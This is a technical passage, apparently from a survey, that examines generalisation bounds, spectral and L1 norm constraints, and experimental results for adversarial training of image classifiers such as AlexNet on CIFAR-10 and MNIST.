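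The penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and it is the same for every input. If the Euclidean length of $w$ is at most $W$, that sum can be as large as $W\sqrt d$, when all the weights have equal size. Random signs attached to $N$ examples typically add up to about √N, so after dividing by $N$, the penalty can add about

$$\frac{\varepsilon W\sqrt d}{\sqrt N}$$

to the Rademacher complexity. Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity can't rise by more than this, and that it is always at least a constant fraction of this amount. It is also never smaller than the complexity without an attack. Limiting the sum of absolute weights to $W$ instead removes the factor of √d, because the penalty is then at most $\varepsilon W$. This is their case for L1 constraints.

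A similar lower bound holds for ReLU networks. If the product of the spectral norms may be as large as $\beta^L$, the complexity under an ℓ∞ attack is at least a constant times

$$\beta^L\;\frac{\bar x + \varepsilon\sqrt d}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\bar x$ is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs. So a spectral limit can't remove the dependence on dimension.

The √d factor is less severe than it sounds because an image's Euclidean norm also grows as √d when its pixels keep their usual brightness. The attack therefore increases the bracketed term by a fraction equal to ε divided by the root-mean-square pixel value. For CIFAR-10 that value is about 0.54, so an attack of 8/255 adds 6%. For MNIST, whose images are mostly black, it is 0.33, so the commonly used radius of 0.3 adds about 90%.

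The same point affects one of Yin and colleagues' experiments. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST digits at three resolutions (196, 784 and 3,136 pixels) and found that the robust gap grew with the number of pixels. To keep the comparison fair, they held each image's Euclidean length constant. But quadrupling the number of pixels halves every pixel value, so the same ε is twice as large relative to each pixel value. The experiment confirms the formula but doesn't show that higher-resolution images are harder to defend.

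In other experiments by Yin and colleagues, a stronger L1 penalty narrowed the robust gap, both for the linear classifiers and for a four-layer ReLU network trained on all of MNIST. They plot the gap rather than robust accuracy, so some of the narrowing may come from a poorer fit to the training data. The L1 penalty was less impressive in Rice and colleagues' table. It was 2.2 points ahead of the L2 penalty at the end of training, but its best result during training was 2.2 points behind the L2 penalty's best.

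### Bounds for networks under attack

For deep networks, the worst perturbation has no simple formula and depends on the weights, so the usual proofs fail. Proofs that peel off a layer, for instance, compare a network with a shallower one on the same inputs, but an attacker would choose different inputs for each.

Farnia and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing particular attacks instead of the worst possible one. They started from the PAC-Bayes argument about noise in the weights. Under attack, that noise also moves the attack itself. The fast gradient method takes the gradient of the loss and rescales it to length ε, so if the gradient is very short, a little noise can swing it in a completely different direction. Farnia and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient is never shorter than some κ. When every layer has spectral norm β, the complexity term grows by a factor of

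$$1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\beta^L\left(\beta + \beta^2 + \dots + \beta^L\right),$$

and the size of the inputs increases by ε.

The proof also needs a smooth activation function, such as ELU or tanh, because a ReLU network's gradient jumps at the boundaries between its linear regions. An arbitrarily small change to the weights could therefore redirect the attack on an image next to a boundary. These theorems don't cover ReLU networks, although Farnia and colleagues found that ReLU and ELU networks generalised about equally well.

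The assumption about κ is hard to meet when the network is very confident. If it assigns 99.9% probability to the right answer, the gradient of the logarithmic loss is at most about $0.0014\,\beta^L$. For three layers with β = 1 and Farnia and colleagues' radius of 2.44, the factor above then exceeds 5,000. A spectral limit helps by keeping the scores closer together, which stops the gradient from vanishing. Farnia and colleagues checked the gradients of a normalised AlexNet on its training images and found that their lengths had a reasonable spread.

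Their bound for the multi-step attack stays finite as the number of steps grows only if

$$\frac{2\alpha}{\kappa}\,\beta^L\left(\beta+\beta^2+\dots+\beta^L\right) < 1,$$

where α is the attack's step size. Under their assumptions, κ can't exceed $\beta^L$, so the left side is at least $2\alpha(\beta + \dots + \beta^L)$. With 15 steps they used α = 2ε/15, or about 0.33, and for AlexNet they chose β = 1.6. The first term alone then comes to 1.04, so the condition fails. With three weight layers, each extra attack step would multiply the bound's attack term by more than 5. The theorem supports the idea of limiting spectral norms but says nothing useful about the size of the gap in that experiment.

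They also cover Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM), in which the attack is limited by a penalty proportional to the squared length of the perturbation instead of a fixed radius. The bound for WRM doesn't need κ, but the penalty must be large enough to outweigh the curvature of the loss.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first bound on the true worst-case loss for networks of any depth. Their argument uses a neat comparison. Take two networks and an input near which the worst loss of the first is higher than the worst loss of the second. Let $x'$ be the perturbed input that is worst for the first network. The second network's loss at $x'$ can't exceed its own worst loss, so the difference between the two worst losses is at most the difference between the two ordinary losses at $x'$. This gets rid of the maximum, and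 a covering argument can proceed. The bound is proportional to

$$(B+\varepsilon)\;n\,\sqrt{L\ln L}\;\prod_l \|W_l\|_F\;/\sqrt N$$

for ℓ2 attacks, where $B$ is the largest input length. Compared with the Frobenius bound for ordinary error, it has an extra factor of the width n.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, removed that factor. They cover each layer with a finite list of matrices that works for every input the attacker could produce, so it no longer matters that the attack depends on the weights. Their bound has almost the same form as Bartlett and colleagues' spectral bound, but uses the size of the perturbed inputs instead of the clean ones. It applies to ReLU networks and assumes nothing about gradients or the particular attack, so it fills the gap in Farnia and colleagues' theory.

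The new bound can be much larger than the later version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound because it measures each matrix by the sum of its absolute entries rather than the sum of its row lengths. For a dense orthogonal matrix of width 784, the first sum is about 22 times the second. The three-layer orthogonal network with a covering bound of 9.1 would therefore have a bound of about 200 under attack, and both are too large to guarantee anything.

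Farnia and colleagues set the ℓ2 radius at 5% of the average image length, so the attack increases the input term in the norm-based bounds by roughly 5%. Yet AlexNet's generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 was 21 points with ordinary training and 49 with adversarial training against the 15-step attack. If the bounds explain this difference at all, it must come from the margins, which the attack reduces, or from the weight norms.

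Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that weight norms were larger after adversarial training, as Liang and Huang had found for layer norms. Xiao and colleagues also found a positive correlation between weight norm and robust gap. These findings make it reasonable to try shrinking the norms, but they don't establish that doing so will help, since adversarial training could enlarge the norms and the gap for separate reasons.

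### Farnia and colleagues' experiments

The 32 adversarial comparisons are part of a set of 42 that also includes the ordinary-training runs. Farnia and colleagues again used 500 validation images to choose β from four to six values in each case. They tested each network against the kind of attack it had trained on. The table shows some of the results for accuracy under the 15-step attack, before and after normalisation.

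| Network and data | Attack | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 99% → 92% | 50% → 62% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 99% → 86% | 44% → 54% |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 99% → 100% | 53% → 58% |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 98% → 62% | 48% → 56% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 99% → 100% | 49% → 55% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 98% → 72% | 44% → 53% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 57% → 55% | 36% → 46% |
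| Two hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 93% → 66% | 35% → 48% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | ℓ2 | 100% → 85% | 78% → 81% |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | ℓ2 | 100% → 100% | 96% → 97% |

These gains are well beyond sampling error and much larger than those from the same method under ordinary training, where AlexNet gained nothing and the largest gain was 5 points. The absence of losses is again weaker evidence for the method, because β could be left unlimited, which imposes no constraint.

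As with ordinary training, the drop in the gap overstates the benefit. Inception's ℓ∞ gap fell from 50 points to 6, but 36 of those 44 points came from lower training accuracy and only 8 from higher test accuracy.

In a few cases the limit improved robustness on training images as well as test images. With the one-step attack, the network with two hidden layers rose from 57% to 66% on training images and from 36% to 49% on test images. On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer rose from 88% to 100% in training and from 88% to 96% in testing, so its gap widened from 0 to 4 points even though it became more robust. Overfitting therefore can't have been the whole problem in these cases. The limit seems to have made adversarial training work better, perhaps by keeping the loss surface from becoming too steep for the optimiser to make progress.

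The norm constraint also made memorisation harder. Without it, AlexNet learned random CIFAR-10 labels under all three attacks, only slightly more slowly than with ordinary training. With a suitable β, it had difficulty fitting random labels but did as well as before, or better, on real test images. For the one-step and multi-step attacks, normalisation tightened the margin-based bound by a factor of about 100,000. The actual generalisation gap for the multi-step ℓ2 attack also fell, but only from 49 points to 30.

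Farnia and colleagues also tested spectral normalisation without adversarial training. It made AlexNet more robust to all three attacks, but less so than adversarial training did. Combining the two methods produced the most robust network.

A separate comparison pitted the spectral limit against other regularisers, again for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the 15-step attack.

| Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
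|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 48% |
| Spectral normalisation | 92% | 60% |
| Weight decay | 84% | 55% |
| Batch normalisation | 100% | 54% |
| Dropout | 99% | 52% |

A version that normalised only the convolution kernels, and so left the layers' true norms above 7, reached 55%. This is good evidence that the size of the norm matters, since the two versions differ in little else. The comparison with the other regularisers is weaker because Farnia and colleagues tuned β but report only one strength each for weight decay and dropout. If the validation set was the same 500 images used to select β, the 60% is also slightly inflated, and every figure in the table is noisy because the set is so small.

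### How much of the gain would survive?

The main runs used no other regulariser, not even weight decay, and Farnia and colleagues describe the accuracies as final ones. An AlexNet that fits every attacked training image but gets half the attacked test images wrong looks like a clear case of robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described two years later. In their CIFAR-10 runs, training too long lowered accuracy by 8.2 points under ℓ∞ attacks and 2.7 points under ℓ2 attacks. If AlexNet behaves similarly, early stopping alone could have produced most of its 10-point ℓ∞ gain but only a small part of its 12-point ℓ2 gain. This is a rough guess, because the networks differ. A comparison of early stopping with and without a spectral limit would help, but neither paper contains one.

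Another weakness is that the attacks used only fifteen gradient steps, which was a respectable test in 2018 but is less strict than AutoAttack. A tight norm limit could also have made the attack less effective by squeezing the network's output scores together. This probably explains little here, since β = 1.6 allows widely separated scores, but only a stronger attack would settle it.

The ℓ2 radius also needs converting to the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1. A radius of 2.44 at 5% of the average image length implies an average length of about 49, but CIFAR-10 images on the usual scale average about 30. A length of 49 does match 28×28 colour crops rescaled to unit variance, which have a length of √2,352, or about 48.5. If the images were rescaled this way, the radius would be very roughly 0.5 on the usual scale, close to the one Rice and colleagues used.

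Adding adversarial training clearly helped Qian and Wegman's nonexpansive networks, but combining it with a constraint gave mixed results in Parseval networks and in Lébé and colleagues' object detector.

### Adversarial training as a local norm constraint

Why would two methods that both limit sensitivity add anything to each other? Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, provide the best clue. Within one linear region, a perturbation $r$ changes the scores by exactly $Jr$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix made by multiplying the weight matrices together with the rows of switched-off units set to zero. An ℓ2 attacker who wants to change the scores as much as possible achieves

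$$\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\|Jr\|_2 \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|J\|_2.$$

Training against this attacker therefore penalises the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image. The gradient of $\tfrac12\|Jr\|_2^2$ is $J^TJr$, so an attack step that follows the gradient and rescales the result is one round of the power iteration used to compute that norm, applied to the whole network. Training on one-step attacks gives poor protection because a single round rarely finds the direction the network stretches most.

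The relevant norm depends on how the attack is measured. If the attacker has a Euclidean budget and tries to change any single score as much as possible, it is the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which is the L2,∞ norm. With an ℓ∞ budget, it is the largest sum of absolute values in a row. Yu and Gao's norm therefore has a natural role in robustness, but when applied to the whole network's Jacobian near each image rather than to each layer separately.

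The equivalence is exact only if the whole attack ball stays inside one linear region and the attack targets the change in scores rather than the usual logarithmic loss. Roth and colleagues found that it holds approximately over the full radius used in training, because adversarial training makes the network much closer to linear around the data, though not around random inputs far from the data.

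One experiment compared the local penalty with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the layers' spectral norms, using CIFAR-10 and two convolutional architectures. The strength of each penalty was set so that clean accuracy matched that of an adversarially trained network. Networks trained with the local penalty were as robust as adversarially trained ones at every attack strength. The spectral-norm penalty barely changed the Jacobian's singular values and added little robustness.

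That result is discouraging for layer-wise constraints used alone, but the networks had batch normalisation, which can undo a limit on the weights. Roth and colleagues also tested a soft penalty rather than a hard limit, and didn't combine it with adversarial training.

Their account suggests why adding a norm constraint to adversarial training might still help. A network can have a small Jacobian at every training image and a large one at a nearby test image, which would produce a robust generalisation gap. Limiting the norm of each layer's weight matrix bounds the Jacobian at every input, including test images. The limit also restricts the slope in the regions between classes that contain no data, where a steep slope does no harm.

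### The optimiser's preferred norm

Even without an explicit constraint, an optimiser tends towards particular solutions among those that fit the data, and these may resist some attacks better than others. Suppose that one input feature equals the label and 99 others equal half the label. Gradient descent converges towards the linear classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, whose weights are proportional to the features. An ℓ∞ attack defeats that classifier at a radius of 0.51, but a classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands attacks until the radius reaches 1. This second classifier has the smallest L1 norm (sum of absolute weights) for its margin, so an optimiser biased towards small L1 norms would find it.

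Tsilivis and colleagues prove a general result for adversarial training of linear classifiers. Steepest descent takes whichever step of a given length lowers the loss most, and the length can be measured in different norms. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent, and the L1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time. If some classifier fits all the attacked training data, steepest descent with an exponential loss and very small steps approaches the classifier that fits the data with the smallest norm, measured in the same way as the step length.

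In simulations, the choice of optimiser hardly affected the generalisation gap without an attack. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the gap was clearly larger with gradient descent than with coordinate descent. Changing the architecture had a similar effect. Writing each weight as a difference of two squares, $u^2 - v^2$, leaves the set of possible classifiers unchanged, but gradient descent on $u$ and $v$ then finds solutions that generalise much better under ℓ∞ attack.

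Yin and colleagues' recommendation of L1 constraints doesn't always hold, even for ℓ∞ attacks, because it depends on how many features the true classifier uses. Suppose there are 10,000 input features, each example has 100 non-zero ones with values of about 1, and the attack has size ε. If the true classifier uses 100 features, the complexity terms are proportional to 100 + 100ε for an L1 constraint and 100 + 1,000ε for an L2 constraint, ignoring a logarithmic factor. These are equal without an attack, and L1's advantage grows with ε. If the true classifier uses all 10,000 features, the terms become 10,000 + 10,000ε for L1 and 1,000 + 10,000ε for L2, so L2 is better.

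For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Tsilivis and colleagues found signs in image classifiers that the choice of optimiser affects robustness more as the attack radius increases. Muon takes steepest-descent steps in the spectral norm, but Yan and colleagues showed, by comparing it with plain gradient descent, that this need not lead to small spectral norms.
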